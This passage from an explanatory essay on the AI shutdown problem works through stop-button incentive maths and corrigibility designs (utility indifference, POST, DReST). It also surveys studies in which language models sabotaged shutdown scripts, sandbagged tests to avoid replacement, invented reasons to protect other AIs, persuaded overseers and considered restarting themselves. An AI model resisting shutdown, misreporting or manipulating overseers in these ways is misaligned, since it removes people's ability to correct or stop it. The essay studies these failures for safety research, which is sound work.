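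Both points seem right, but they leave open what a program reads from that place once the anvil has landed. It might find nothing to read and loop forever, or it might read blanks with a reward of 0. Either would work as a model of death, because a permanent reward of zero has the same value as death. AIXI's defender in the dialogue argues that an endless run of zeros is "enough", and the proof by Martin and colleagues two years later supports her on this point. Bensinger replied that AIXI's past rewards will have gone up and down in complicated ways, with every run of zeros eventually ending, so a permanent run will look unlikely. That is a claim about which programs are shortest, and neither side proved anything about it.

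Experience can teach AIXI only a limited amount about its own destruction. A commenter called cromulented noted that if AIXI watches an identical machine being crushed, its own percepts continue, so the crushing is just one more thing it has seen. In a case that itaibn0 proposed, AIXI runs on several machines in different places that share their data. When one is destroyed, AIXI can no longer see or act there, and it could learn from this that losing the others would be bad for it too. This is better evidence than seeing an identical machine crushed, but it still covers only the loss of some of the machines.

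A trainer could also punish the agent as it approaches a danger. Bensinger objected that some dangers come without warning, and that small, passing punishments don't teach an agent to fear getting zero reward forever. If AIXI suspected that there was a large reward at the bottom of a cliff, it might jump to find out. He thought that deterring it might require an expected punishment about as large as all the reward it could still collect before its horizon. An agent with positive rewards stands to lose that same amount by dying, so the trainer would be manually adding a penalty that a correct belief about death would provide automatically.

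According to a comment by Wyeth under the dialogue, Hutter expects the problem not to matter in practice, because an agent that sees its own arm move through its camera will form a model of its hardware, except perhaps for the part that produces and stores its actions. This is plausible for the arm, but the agent can't keep acting if the anvil destroys the excepted part. AIXI's beliefs about that part depend on the weights it starts with, and if it takes a risk and survives, its estimate of the danger falls.

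### The shortfall as ignorance

The discussion so far has assumed that missing probability, or semimeasure loss, is a chance of death. Wyeth and Hutter question this in *Value Under Ignorance*, where they write that they know of no strong arguments that the two tend to coincide. Wyeth repeats in *AIXI with general utility functions* that nobody has sufficiently justified the interpretation as death. The missing probability is the same whether the computer in a program's simulated warehouse has been crushed or the program has got stuck in a calculation.

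Wyeth and Hutter propose interpreting the missing probability as total ignorance about what comes next. The agent's beliefs then correspond to a family of ordinary probability distributions, one for each way of dividing the missing probability among possible continuations. The agent needs a further rule to choose an action using this family. Wyeth and Hutter study a pessimistic rule, in which the agent evaluates each policy under the distribution that is worst for that policy, then chooses the policy with the best result.

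If the lowest possible reward is 0, the worst that can follow a silence is an endless run of zeros. Each policy then has the same value under pessimism about the unknown as it does under the death reading, so an agent with rewards between 0 and 1 behaves the same way under both.

With any other lowest reward, the two readings give different values. The lowest reward in the perilous environment is 1, so the pessimistic rule credits the risky policy with at least 1 at every step, including those after a silence, and with an extra 1 at each step the agent reaches. Wyeth and Hutter note that this makes the policy worth more than 2/3. Its exact value is $1 + \tfrac{1}{3} = \tfrac{4}{3}$, which is higher than the safe policy's value of 1, so the pessimistic agent takes the coin toss that the other agent refuses. This is a mistake if the interaction really does end half the time, as the example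 stipulates, because the agent will then collect only 2/3 on average. But it would be the right choice if the silence were only a gap in the agent's predictions.

A third option is to ignore the programs that have stopped producing output and scale up the probabilities the others predict so that they add up to 1. The risky policy is then worth 2. An agent that did this would assign no probability to its own ending, so Bensinger's charge would be literally true of it. Wyeth and Hutter think some rescaling of this kind might be justified, since ignorance alone is no reason for pessimism, but they know of no canonical way to do it.

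The effect of adding a constant to every reward also depends on the reading. On the death reading, the ending is always worth zero, so the shift can change whether the agent prefers ending to continuing. Under the pessimistic rule, the agent assigns the lowest reward on the scale to every step after the ending, so the ending's value shifts along with the rewards. Subtracting a constant from every reward then lowers the value of every policy by the same amount and changes no decision. If the lowest reward is −1, the agent values its ending at −1 for each remaining step, and it can never prefer that to staying in the interaction. The self-terminating agent that Martin and colleagues proposed would therefore not terminate itself if it followed this rule.

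Wyeth and Hutter's more general utility functions show that what follows an agent's death does not have to count as zero. On the death reading, a designer who replaces the sum of rewards with another utility function has to assign a utility to histories that stop as well as to those that continue, and could score a history that stops above or below all its possible continuations. A sum of rewards sets this utility implicitly, by adding nothing after the last percept.

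## Why such an agent still resists being stopped early

An agent that doesn't care what happens after its shutdown can still care when the shutdown happens. If the owner stops the warehouse agent after step four instead of step ten, the agent loses six rewards. That gives it a motive to prevent the stop, even if it has no fear of death and no interest in the building's future.

### What a stop button is worth disabling for

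Suppose the owner installs a stop button and will press it after step four with probability $p$. The agent ships one crate at every step. If it leaves the button alone, it is sure of four crates and has a chance of $1-p$ of shipping the other six, so its expected total is

$$4 + 6(1-p) = 10 - 6p$$

It can instead spend one of the first four steps disabling the button. It ships nothing in that step but runs to step ten, for a total of 9 crates. Disabling the button is better when $9 > 10 - 6p$, or $p > 1/6$. If the owner has a 50% chance of pressing the button, disabling it yields 9 crates, while leaving it alone yields 7 on average.

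If $n$ steps would remain after the stop and disabling the button costs $c$ crates, the agent disables it when

$$pn > c$$

The agent's motive to resist therefore shrinks as the end approaches. If the owner might press the button after step eight, the agent can lose only two crates, so it gives up one crate to protect them only if $p$ is above $1/2$. If the owner might press it after step nine, the agent can lose only one crate, and giving up another to protect it never leaves the agent better off.

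If the agent can disable the button without losing a step, any chance of an early stop gives it a reason to do so. It also has reason to influence the owner. With six steps at stake, a message that lowers $p$ from 0.5 to 0.3 is worth 1.2 crates, so the agent would spend a step composing it. The same potential loss can also help the owner. For instance, if opening a door ends the agent's rewards, the agent has a reason to keep the door shut.

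Discounting weakens the agent's motive to resist. Suppose the agent decides at step four and multiplies each later reward by 0.9 per step of delay. The six crates at stake are then worth about 4.2, and the threshold for $p$ rises from 0.17 to 0.24. With a factor of 0.5, the six crates are worth slightly less than one crate, so the agent leaves the button alone even if the owner is certain to press it.

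*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) describes a theorem by Krakovna and Kramar in which discounting matters in a similar way. They take any reward function that makes shutting down the best action and swap the reward of the shutdown state with that of a state the agent can keep returning to. If discounting is weak enough, shutting down is then no longer best. Krakovna and Kramar assume that training is equally likely to produce any reward function that fits the training data, and conclude that agents in some new situations would very probably avoid shutdown. Thorstad finds that assumption implausible because trained systems carry over what they learned from similar situations. His objection concerns how common the motive to avoid shutdown is among trained systems. It doesn't affect the warehouse calculation, because the rewards there are given.

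Thorstad also discusses a theorem by Elliott Thornley about an agent that can prevent a button press, leave the button alone or press it itself. Thornley assumes, among other things, that the agent doesn't mind tampering in itself. If the agent prefers the outcome it expects from continuing to run, it reliably prevents the press, and if it prefers the outcome it expects after a press, it reliably presses the button. Thorstad replies that this leaves out the human's request to stop. The request is evidence that carrying on may end badly, and an agent that respects human preferences may also object to defying it.

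Whether a shutdown request gives an agent less reason to resist depends on what the agent values. Suppose a warehouse agent is rewarded for moving crates over ten steps and cares about nothing afterward. If its owner wants to stop it because the conveyor is about to jam, the agent can infer that it has few crates left to lose, so it has less reason to resist. If the owner wants to stop it because a valve in the basement will burst after step ten, the request gives the agent no new information about its rewards. The agent can believe the warning completely and still disable the off button. Its motive to resist comes from the rewards it would lose, and its indifference to the burst valve removes one consideration that could have outweighed that motive.

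### When the motive disappears

The agent has nothing to gain from resisting if it cannot influence how long it runs. Suppose the power company will cut the supply after step four whatever the agent does. Disabling the button would not give it more time, so the agent ships four crates. The length can be uncertain, but the agent must believe that it can't affect it. If a plan for keeping the power on requires giving up one crate, and the agent thinks the plan has more than a one-in-six chance of working, it will try the plan.

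The agent also has no motive to resist being stopped when it expects no further reward. Martin and colleagues showed that ending is worth zero to such an agent, so once the last crate has gone and every remaining step would bring 0, continuing is worth the same as ending.

An agent with a single-step horizon has no motive to disable the button either, because doing so would mean losing a crate now to protect later crates that it doesn't count. If the agent loses nothing by disabling the button, the two options tie, and it might still disable the button because of how it breaks ties. The same is true of an agent that expects no further reward.

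### Caring about the ending and caring about the aftermath

Agents can differ in whether they value what happens after they stop and in whether they care how long they run. This gives four combinations, each with a simple example in the warehouse.

| | Cares how long it runs | Neutral about how long it runs |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores the aftermath | Counts its own ten rewards | Counts only the reward at the current step |
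| Values the aftermath | Counts every crate anyone ships, and has no replacement | Counts every crate anyone ships, and has an equally good replacement |

The two agents in the bottom row have the same values and differ only in their circumstances. Suppose such an agent counts all the crates that leave the building through step ten, and that if the owner stops it after step four, a replacement takes over and ships $s$ crates per step. Leaving the button alone is then worth $10 - 6p(1-s)$, and the agent disables it only when

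$$p(1-s) > \tfrac{1}{6}$$

If the replacement works at nine-tenths of the agent's speed, even a stop that is certain to happen means a loss of only 0.6 of a crate, so the agent lets the owner press the button. If the replacement is faster, the agent prefers to be stopped. This agent accepts shutdown more readily because it cares about what happens afterward, and the work it values continues. The agent that counts only its own rewards gains nothing from the replacement's crates and still disables the button.

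Caring about what happens after shutdown can also make an agent resist it more. If the replacement ruined a crate at every step, $s$ would be −1, and the agent would disable the button at any $p$ above $1/12$, half the threshold of the agent that ignores the aftermath. Because the agent's resistance depends on its replacement, designers who want it to be neutral about how long it runs, whatever the replacement, have to build that neutrality into its preferences.

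### Language models that interfered with shutdown

Since 2025, researchers have tested whether large language models, which are often given tools for operating a computer, let people shut them down in the middle of a task. Palisade Research, which studies dangerous AI behaviour, ran the experiments that began the current debate. According to the newsletter Import AI (2025), models from Google, OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic worked through basic maths problems. After the third problem, the model was warned that the computer would shut down when it asked for the next one. According to *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026), OpenAI's o3 interfered with the shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 runs without an instruction to allow the shutdown, and in 7 of 100 runs with one. The Claude and Gemini models complied almost every time.

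Palisade's full study, by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, covered thirteen models. Thorstad reports that o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4 resisted shutdown in 88 to 95 per cent of runs. An instruction to allow shutdown cut the rate to 2 per cent in o3 and to zero in GPT-5, but only to 72 per cent in Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted in 2 per cent of runs when the prompt ranked shutdown above every other instruction. Thorstad thinks the study is weak evidence about catastrophes because it covers one harmless task, most of the remaining resistance came from one of the thirteen models, and clearer instructions reduced it further.

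The main rival explanation is that the instructions were ambiguous. For *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, Google DeepMind's interpretability team rebuilt the environment and tested Gemini 2.5 Pro with a stricter measure that counted anything other than an immediate shutdown as a failure. The model complied in 7 per cent of 1,000 runs, though many of the failures were attempts to submit or save its answers early. Telling the model in advance to comply raised the figure to 84 per cent. Compliance reached 100 per cent when the team stated that shutdown took precedence and told the model which command to call, and it stayed at 100 per cent when they added that a newer model would wipe and replace Gemini. The o3 and o4-mini models also complied in all 500 runs under the same prompts.

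The team also moved the shutdown to after the model had submitted its answers, and all three models complied every time. This fits the forfeited-reward argument, since the agent would have no reward left to expect, but we would equally expect it from a model that simply wanted to do everything the user had asked.

A one-week project published by BlueDot, which runs AI safety courses, repeated the tests from both sides of the dispute on o4-mini. With Palisade's prompts, the model bypassed the shutdown in about 15 of 100 runs, compared with 23.4 per cent in Palisade's larger sample. It never did so in 100 runs with prompts modelled on Google DeepMind's, though that result is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 3 per cent.

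Commenters under the Google DeepMind article disagreed about what the clarified prompts had proved. One argued that a model may recognise that avoiding shutdown would help it reach its goal but give more weight to an explicit order, so the order would hide the reasoning without removing it. One of the investigators replied that there is a narrow version of this reasoning, in which a model resists because this shutdown would stop this task. He distinguished it from a general tendency to preserve itself that a model might have learned in training, and thought the narrow version and ordinary instruction-following explained all the results. The stop-button calculation is the narrow kind, since the agent protects the button's target only for the sake of six crates. It also supports the commenter, because the same calculation applies to any task with reward still to come.

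Palisade Research's *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models, on robots!* later moved the test to a robot dog patrolling a room. The language model controlling the dog could see through its camera when a person pressed a red shutdown button. The model acted to prevent the shutdown in 3 of 10 physical trials and 52 of 100 simulated ones. Explicit instructions to allow shutdown reduced the behaviour but did not eliminate it in simulation.

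### Wider tests and mixed reasons

Results from one maths exercise may not generalise, so Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026), in *ShutdownMod*, built shutdown tests from recordings of agents working on software. They cut each recording short, inserted a request to stop and gave it to a model to continue. They ran 63,000 tests on seven models, and gave the models a way to check that the request came from an authorised operator. Across two benchmarks and a set of real developer sessions, the models failed to comply in 0.8, 3.6 and 1.4 per cent of tests respectively. The worst result was 11.7 per cent, for Qwen 3.8 27B on one benchmark. Without the authentication check, that figure rose to 47.5 per cent, and Claude Fable 5's rate on the same benchmark rose from 0 to 23 per cent.

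Much of the apparent resistance was therefore uncertainty about who was asking. Complying too readily is also a fault. Gemini 3.1 Pro almost always complied with genuine requests, but it also stopped for 26 of 32 fake ones planted in its data. Doubt about authority can't explain all the resistance, because 61 per cent of the refusals and delays in the developer sessions came after the model had confirmed that the request was genuine. Some models said that the task came first or that they had nearly finished.

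The tests also start too late to catch some forms of resistance. Biyani and colleagues acknowledge that an agent would score as fully compliant if it persuaded its operator never to ask for a shutdown. For the warehouse agent, this can be the easiest way to avoid being shut down.

*SurvAIval* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied cases where a simulated person gave an agent a decision about itself, such as whether to accept deletion, give up computing power or report its own fault. The study counted any behaviour that prevented, delayed or protested against the change as self-preservation, a much broader measure than Palisade's. Across fifteen models, self-preservation occurred in 26.4 per cent of 6,944 episodes, ranging from 4 per cent for Gemini 4 Argon to 64 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro. In 70 per cent of those cases, the step the person needed never happened.

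In these cases the agents gave their own fate as a reason 37 per cent of the time, the task 30 per cent and other people 19 per cent. A stated reason may not be the real one, but different changes to the scenario affected different reasons. When the researchers replaced permanent deletion with a temporary restriction, cases in which agents cited their own fate fell from 10 to 3 per cent of all episodes, while cases citing the task stayed at 12 per cent. When they made the work less likely to fail without the agent, cases citing the task roughly halved and the others did not change. Task completion therefore explains a large part of what the agents did, but not all of it.

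### Why the results do not reveal a reward-only motive

The warehouse agent resists because it will lose reward. A language model was shaped by rewards during training but receives none during these tests. That training could have produced a system that follows instructions, finishes what it starts, acts out the part of a threatened machine, or aims at reward. Google DeepMind's team found that in a third of the runs in which Gemini failed to comply, its output raised the possibility that getting around the shutdown was the real puzzle.

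An on-episode reward-seeker, a trained system that aims only at reward in the current episode, could show both behaviours at issue in the Palisade dispute. It would finish the maths problems if it expected a grader to count correct answers, and would shut down under clearer instructions if it expected the grader to penalise disobedience. A model that sincerely tried to follow its instructions would behave the same way, so these experiments can't distinguish between the two.

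Timing may not be a better test, because a reward-seeker and a model that dislikes leaving work unfinished could both resist more strongly near the end. The warehouse agent earns a crate at every step, so its motive shrinks as its remaining steps run out. But a programmer's reward may come only when the whole task is finished. The full reward then stays at stake until the last step, and its expected value grows as the risk of failure falls. Biyani and colleagues found no consistent decline in non-compliance. On one benchmark, it rose from 0.3 per cent early in the recordings to 1.2 per cent at the end. On the other, it peaked near the middle, and in the developer sessions it stayed roughly flat.

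Some of the behaviour concerns what happens after the agent stops, and is harder to attribute to reward in the current episode. Zhang and colleagues asked a coding agent to uninstall itself and delete its memory. It resisted in 10 per cent of episodes, and in 54 per cent when the memory also held the only copy of a free clinic's notes. The harm to the clinic would come after the agent had ended, so an agent that valued only its own percepts would disregard it. In another scenario, agents deliberately gave wrong answers on a test in 24 per cent of episodes when a high score would lead to their replacement and the deletion of their weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), against 5 per cent when it would not. If the test itself earned reward, an agent that sought only reward within the episode would have answered correctly.

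Models have also protected other systems. DIGIT, a technology news site, reports that researchers at two University of California campuses gave seven models tasks that would lead to another AI's shutdown. The models acted to prevent it, although nobody had given them an instruction or incentive to do so. According to Fortune (2026), Gemini 3 Pro invented technical reasons for marking the other system's wrong answers as correct, while Claude Haiku 4.5 openly refused the task. Fortune also reported that the researchers suggested the models might be reproducing human concern for others or a general aversion to harming other agents. The warehouse agent, by contrast, would add nothing to its ten rewards by keeping another system running.

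One incident outside a test looks similar. IT之家's *得知将被关停后，OpenAI内部模型曾考虑实现自我重启* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes an OpenAI model that learned from a chat that a system update would shut down its instance while it was assisting a researcher. It considered setting up an outside job to restart itself, but dropped the idea, wrote handoff notes and warned the researcher about the interruption. After receiving a missing access key, it moved itself to the new setup. Notes for a successor are useful only after the writer has gone, so they may suggest that the model cared about what happened after its shutdown, but it could also have written them because training had rewarded orderly handovers.

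That last possibility applies to the clinic's notes and the protected systems too, since an agent may expect a grader to approve of concern for others. None of these experiments isolated a reward motive. To do that, an experimenter would have to keep the instructions and the consequences for other people fixed, tell the model how much reward remained, and check whether resistance rose with that amount and vanished when it reached zero.

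## Designs that make an agent neutral about how long it runs

The warehouse agent ignores what happens after its shutdown, yet it will give up a crate to disable the stop button. A designer who wants the agent to be neutral about how long it runs, so that it never gives up anything to run longer or shorter, has to build that in. One proposal compensates the agent for the reward it loses by being stopped. Another trains it to have no preference between runs of different lengths. A third goes beyond neutrality by making shutdown the agent's goal.

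### Paying the agent for a stop

The simplest payment is a fixed one. Suppose the agent's score is the number of crates it ships if it runs to step ten, and a fixed number $c$ if the owner presses the button after step four. Leaving the button alone is then worth

$$10(1-p) + cp$$

Only $c = 10$ removes both the agent's motive to disable the button and its motive to get the button pressed. With $c = 4$, the score counts only the crates the agent has shipped, as before. With $c = 7$, the agent still disables the button when $p$ is above $1/3$. With $c = 12$, it spends a step persuading the owner to press the button, because stopping now scores higher than a full day's work.

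In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) prove a general version of this. The agent will give up some utility to prevent the press if the reward for it is low enough, and to cause it if the reward is high enough. They also point out that a reward that starts out right can become wrong. If the conveyor breaks at step two and the agent expects to ship only six crates in all, a reward of ten gives it a reason to get itself stopped.

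Stuart Armstrong, then at the University of Oxford, proposed a payment that adjusts itself, a method known as utility indifference. Soares and colleagues analyse a version in which the agent takes an action $a_1$, observes whether anyone has pressed the button, and then takes a final action. One utility function, $U_N$, scores its normal work, and another, $U_S$, scores how well it shuts down. The combined utility is

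$$U = \begin{cases} U_N & \text{if nobody presses the button} \\ U_S + f(a_1) & \text{if someone presses it} \end{cases}$$

$$f(a_1) = \mathbb{E}[U_N \mid \text{no press};\, a_1] - \mathbb{E}[U_S \mid \text{press};\, a_1]$$

The first term of $f$ adds the score the agent would have expected from its normal work if nobody had pressed the button, and the second subtracts the score it expects for shutting down. For any first action, the agent therefore expects the same total score whether or not someone presses the button.

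In the warehouse, let $U_N$ count crates and let $U_S$ be 0 for a clean shutdown. If the agent leaves the button alone, it expects 10 without a press, so $f$ makes its expected utility 10 with a press too. If it spends a step disabling the button, it gets 9 either way. It therefore leaves the button alone even when the owner is almost certain to press it. If the owner does press it, $f$ is already fixed, so the agent takes the final action with the highest $U_S$, which is to shut down.

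The agent also plans as if nobody will press the button. Suppose it can spend the first three steps assembling a second conveyor and then ship two crates per step. That yields 14 crates instead of 10 if it runs to step ten, but only 2 instead of 4 if the owner stops it after step four. An agent that counted only the crates it shipped would build the conveyor only if $p$ were below $2/3$. The compensated agent builds it at any $p$ below 1, because its compensation after a stop is based on the 14 crates it would have shipped.

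Another proposal is to make the agent actually believe that shutdown is impossible. Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, object that the agent might discover the truth, or that the false belief might lead to other false beliefs that make it less capable. Utility indifference avoids both problems because the agent can know exactly how likely someone is to press the shutdown button.

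### Subagents that nobody can stop

Compensation fails when the agent builds or programs other machines, which Soares and colleagues call subagents. Suppose the warehouse agent writes the software for a robotic forklift. Making the forklift obey the stop button takes a step and reduces the crate count by one. Without that feature, pressing the button stops the agent, but the forklift keeps driving and does damage $D$. The designer has anticipated this and set $U_S$ to $-D$ in that case.

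The penalty has no effect on the agent's choice. If it skips the feature, $f$ is $10 - (-D) = 10 + D$, and its total after a press is

$$-D + (10 + D) = 10$$

If it includes the feature, its total is 9. It therefore skips the feature however large $D$ is. Soares and colleagues prove that this holds for any loss in $U_N$, however small, and any gain in $U_S$, however large. They trace the failure to a conflict between two of their requirements. An agent that behaves exactly like a $U_N$-maximiser before the button is pressed cannot give up any $U_N$ to make sure it can be stopped. They say Armstrong's own version avoids this failure but still leads the agent to act as if it had false beliefs, for instance by taking bad gambles.

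Whether the compensated agent cares about harm after shutdown therefore depends on how the harm arises. If $U_N$ subtracts the damage from the flood due after step ten, the agent seals the valve whenever the damage exceeds one crate, even if the owner will probably stop it early. The agent is neutral about how long it runs but still cares about what happens afterwards. But it ignores harm that follows only if someone presses the button, such as the runaway forklift, because the compensation cancels that harm. If $U_N$ counts only the agent's own ten rewards, the agent ignores both the flood and the forklift.

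### Paying for luck it did not have

The second failure comes from the words "no press" in the formula. Soares and colleagues give the example of an agent that scores 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. If the agent only watches the toss, its expected score is 5. It could instead build an arm that presses its stop button if the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only after heads, so the agent's expected score given no press is 10, and the formula also gives it 10 after tails. The agent therefore builds the arm, even though the arm doesn't affect the coin.

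An agent that cannot reach its shutdown button might "manage the news" by committing itself to destructive behaviour after any disappointment, so that its programmers press the button for it. It also has an incentive to stop them from shutting it down after good news.

Soares and colleagues suggest replacing the conditional expectation with a counterfactual one, in which the agent asks what would have happened if something outside its control had set the button differently. A comment under *A shutdown problem proposal*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives a version that it attributes to Soares:

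$$U = \begin{cases} U_N + \mathbb{E}[U_S \mid do(\text{press})] & \text{if nobody presses} \\ U_S + \mathbb{E}[U_N \mid do(\text{no press})] & \text{if someone presses} \end{cases}$$

Here $do(\text{press})$ means that an outside intervention sets the button to pressed. The agent now counts both its work and its shutdown, whether or not the button is actually pressed. Skipping the forklift's stop feature is worth $10 - D$ and including it is worth 9, so the agent includes it when $D$ is above 1. This deals with the subagent problem in the example, but the agent does less normal work. It would give up the crate even if the chance of a press were one in a million, because the formula ignores that chance.

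Whether this also stops the agent from managing the news depends on how the agent evaluates the counterfactual. If it averages over both results of the toss, it credits itself with 5 after tails and a press, so the arm still raises its expected value from 5 to 7.5. If it holds the actual result of the toss fixed, tails is worth 0 with or without a press, so the arm adds nothing.

The remaining question is how much effort an agent should put into keeping its machines stoppable. Soares and colleagues note that "at all costs" is a bad answer, because the agent might use up valuable resources repeatedly checking that it could still shut down. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) presents a later construction that works with any goal. It meets Soares and colleagues' requirements that the agent shut down on request, neither prevent nor cause the shutdown button press, and otherwise pursue its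 original goal. An extension covers newly created agents.

### Preferences only between runs of the same length

The fixed payment worked only at exactly 10. Thornley's theorem about the stop button implies that neutrality is just as fragile in ordinary agents, because even a slight preference for one outcome determines what they do to the button.

The theorems all assume that the agent's preferences are complete. If such an agent has no preference between two options, they are exactly tied, and any small improvement to one breaks the tie. *The shutdown problem*, an earlier statement of Thornley's proposal, contrasts this indifference with a preferential gap, a lack of preference that can survive a small improvement. For example, someone torn between becoming a nurse or a carpenter might still be torn after hearing that the carpentry job pays fifty pounds more a year.

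Thornley proposes training agents to have such gaps between any two runs of different lengths. Under his condition, called Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories (POST), an agent may prefer one run to another only if both last equally long. The warehouse agent would prefer shipping ten crates to nine in a ten-step run, and four crates to three in a four-step run. It would have no preference between shipping four crates in four steps and shipping ten, or even a thousand, in ten steps. Thornley and colleagues define an agent as preferring one option to another if it always chooses that option, and as lacking a preference if it chooses between the two at random.

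This definition suggests that the agent would toss a coin over whether to disable its stop button. Thornley and colleagues answer that a deployed agent rarely chooses between runs of known length. It chooses between actions that each leave several lengths possible, with different probabilities. Suppose that a disabled button still works occasionally:

| | If the run ends after step four | If the run ends after step ten |
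|---|---|---|
| Leaves the button alone | 4 crates | 10 crates |
| Disables the button | 3 crates | 9 crates |

Disabling the button makes the ten-step run more likely, but the agent gives up a crate whether the run is long or short. Thornley and colleagues assume that an agent with no preference between two outcomes will not give anything up to make one of them more likely. An agent that did would be like someone who freely decides to toss a coin and then pays to have it biased. Under this assumption, the agent always leaves the button alone.

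The argument holds only if resisting shutdown makes the agent do worse at its task for at least one run length and better for none. This is usually true, because interfering with the button leaves less time for stacking crates. But if the quickest place to stack crates is in front of the button, the agent will stack them there and block the owner's way without intending to.

Thorstad compares this reasoning to a bad argument for not paying taxes: whether or not you go to jail, you will be better off having kept the money, so you should not pay. This ignores that paying makes jail less likely. The comparison is not quite fair to the agent, because the taxpayer prefers freedom to jail, while the agent does not prefer ten steps to four, although its owner does. Suppose the agent can ship one extra crate in the first four steps by blocking a fire exit, and that this raises the chance of being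 stopped after step four from 1 to 99 per cent. The agent blocks the exit because it gains a crate at either length. The expected total then falls from 9.94 crates to 5.06. The agent won't resist being stopped, so the owner can at least retrain it.

Thorstad also argues that this loss has no upper limit. An agent trained for neutrality chooses at random between a short run and a long one, no matter how many more coins the long run offers. He counts this as a safety tax, a loss of performance that people accept for safety, and doubts that anyone has shown that the danger justifies it.

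Thornley has a more detailed account of how such an agent should behave when the length is uncertain. As Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, explain, he proves that POST and some further conditions imply a rule called Neutrality+. The agent chooses the action $X$ with the highest value of

$$\sum_{l} u(X \mid l)$$

where $u(X \mid l)$ is the expected utility of $X$ if the run has length $l$. An ordinary expected utility would multiply each term by the probability of that length given the action. Leaving out those probabilities makes the agent behave as though it could not influence how long it runs.

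Such an agent can still invest. It builds the second conveyor because that scores $2 + 14 = 16$, while ordinary shipping scores $4 + 10 = 14$. The designer can also make some run lengths count for more by scaling their utilities. If the four-step run counts three times as much, the conveyor scores 20 and ordinary shipping scores 22, so the agent ships crates straight away. The designer can't adjust the compensated agent this way, because it always plans for the run in which nobody stops it.

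### Training agents to choose a length at random

Ordinary training rewards an agent for finding the best action and sticking to it, so it tends to remove randomness. Thornley and colleagues therefore designed a reward called DReST, short for Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories. The agent goes through the same small environment many times in a row. In run $i$, the reward for collecting a coin of value $c$ is

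$$\lambda^{\,N - \frac{i-1}{k}} \cdot \frac{c}{m}$$

Here $N$ is the number of earlier runs in the series with the same length as this one, $k$ is the number of lengths available, and $\lambda$ is a number between 0 and 1. Dividing by $m$, the most the agent could collect in a run of that length, makes the best short run and the best long run equally rewarding. The fraction $(i-1)/k$ is the number of times each length would have come up so far if the agent had chosen them all equally often. The exponent is positive for a length the agent has chosen more often than that, which shrinks the reward, and negative for one it has chosen less often, which increases it.

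With two lengths and $\lambda = 0.9$, the agent's coins in the second run are multiplied by 0.95 if it repeats its first length and by 1.05 if it switches. The agent cannot see or remember its earlier choice, so it can't alternate on purpose and does best by choosing at random each time. Over two runs, always choosing the same length earns at most 1.95, while choosing each length with equal probability earns up to 2.00 on average. Thornley and colleagues prove that for any series of more than one run, every policy with the highest expected reward chooses each length with equal probability and collects as much as possible at each.

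They measure these two qualities separately. Neutrality is the entropy of the agent's choice of length,

$$-\sum_{l} \Pr(l)\,\log_2 \Pr(l)$$

which, with two lengths, is 1 for an even split and 0 for an agent that always chooses the same one. Usefulness is the average share of the available coins that the agent collects, where "available" means within reach in a run of the length it chose.

The first experiments used gridworlds, small grids in which an agent moves one square at a time. In the main gridworld, a run ended after four moves unless the agent stepped on a button that added four more. The best coin within reach was worth 2 in a short run and 3 in a long one. Thornley and colleagues trained ten agents with DReST and ten with an ordinary reward for coins, each for 131,072 runs. The ordinary agents almost always pressed the button. The DReST agents pressed it about half the time and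 went for the best coin within reach either way.

These agents learned a separate set of action probabilities for every situation in a single grid, so experiments with them could not show whether neutrality carries over to new situations. Cullen and colleagues tested this in April 2026 by training neural networks on 976 gridworlds with two standard algorithms, PPO and A2C, and evaluating them on 200 others. They also fine-tuned a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, on 400 multiple-choice questions that described a gridworld in words, and tested it on 1,000 questions with larger coin values.

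| Agent | Usefulness, ordinary reward | Usefulness, DReST | Neutrality, ordinary reward | Neutrality, DReST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single gridworld | 0.936 | 0.900 | 0.199 | 0.995 |
| PPO, new gridworlds | 0.667 | 0.742 | 0.000 | 0.747 |
| A2C, new gridworlds | 0.635 | 0.742 | 0.000 | 0.769 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, new questions | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.966 |

Neutrality carried over imperfectly. An agent that chose one length about 79 per cent of the time would score 0.75. In the new gridworlds, the DReST networks also collected a larger share of the available coins than the ordinary networks, which did better in the gridworlds they had trained on. Cullen and colleagues suggest that the randomness kept the DReST networks from memorising the training set. But the usefulness scores do not resolve Thorstad's objection, because an agent gets full marks for collecting everything within reach in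 a short run, even if it could have collected more in a longer one.

Another problem is that in real tasks, trainers may not know the best possible result for each length and so cannot set $m$. Thornley and colleagues tested the effect of removing $m$ from the reward in a gridworld with two coins. Neutrality stayed above 0.5, which corresponds to a split of about 89 to 11, as long as one coin was worth between a tenth of the other and ten times as much. They argue that an uneven split may be enough, because an agent that sometimes freely takes the short run would still be foolish to give something up to get the long one.

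The experiment closest to actual shutdown resistance is less encouraging. Cullen and colleagues gave their language models 100 scenarios, each with two options. Influencing a human overseer brought a higher expected reward overall, but leaving the overseer alone brought more reward for any given run length. The ordinarily trained model influenced the overseer 91 per cent of the time and the DReST model 47 per cent. The drop is large, but an agent that followed Neutrality+ would never have influenced the overseer, and a model choosing at random would have done so about half the time. The DReST model may have learned to choose randomly without learning Neutrality+, which is supposed to follow from choosing randomly. Cullen and colleagues list a proper test of Neutrality+ as future work.

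### What a neutral agent may still value

POST doesn't specify what makes one ten-step run better than another. An agent that ranks runs of equal length by its own rewards alone would ship the tenth crate and let the basement flood after shutdown. If it also subtracted the flood damage, it would seal the valve instead whenever the damage outweighed one crate. Neither version would interfere with the stop button. An agent can therefore be neutral about length whether or not it cares what happens after shutdown, so a designer has to settle the two separately.

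The forklift example shows how much the second choice matters. Making the forklift stoppable means moving one fewer crate at either length, so an agent that counts only crates won't do it, and POST gives it no reason to. If the agent also counts the damage $D$ that a runaway forklift does after a stop at step four, leaving out the feature scores $(4 - D) + 10$ under Neutrality+ and including it scores $3 + 9$, so the agent includes it when $D$ is above 2. POST does not solve the subagent problem by itself, but it lets a penalty for unstoppable machines affect the agent's choice, whereas the original compensation formula cancels that penalty.

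### Agents that want to be switched off

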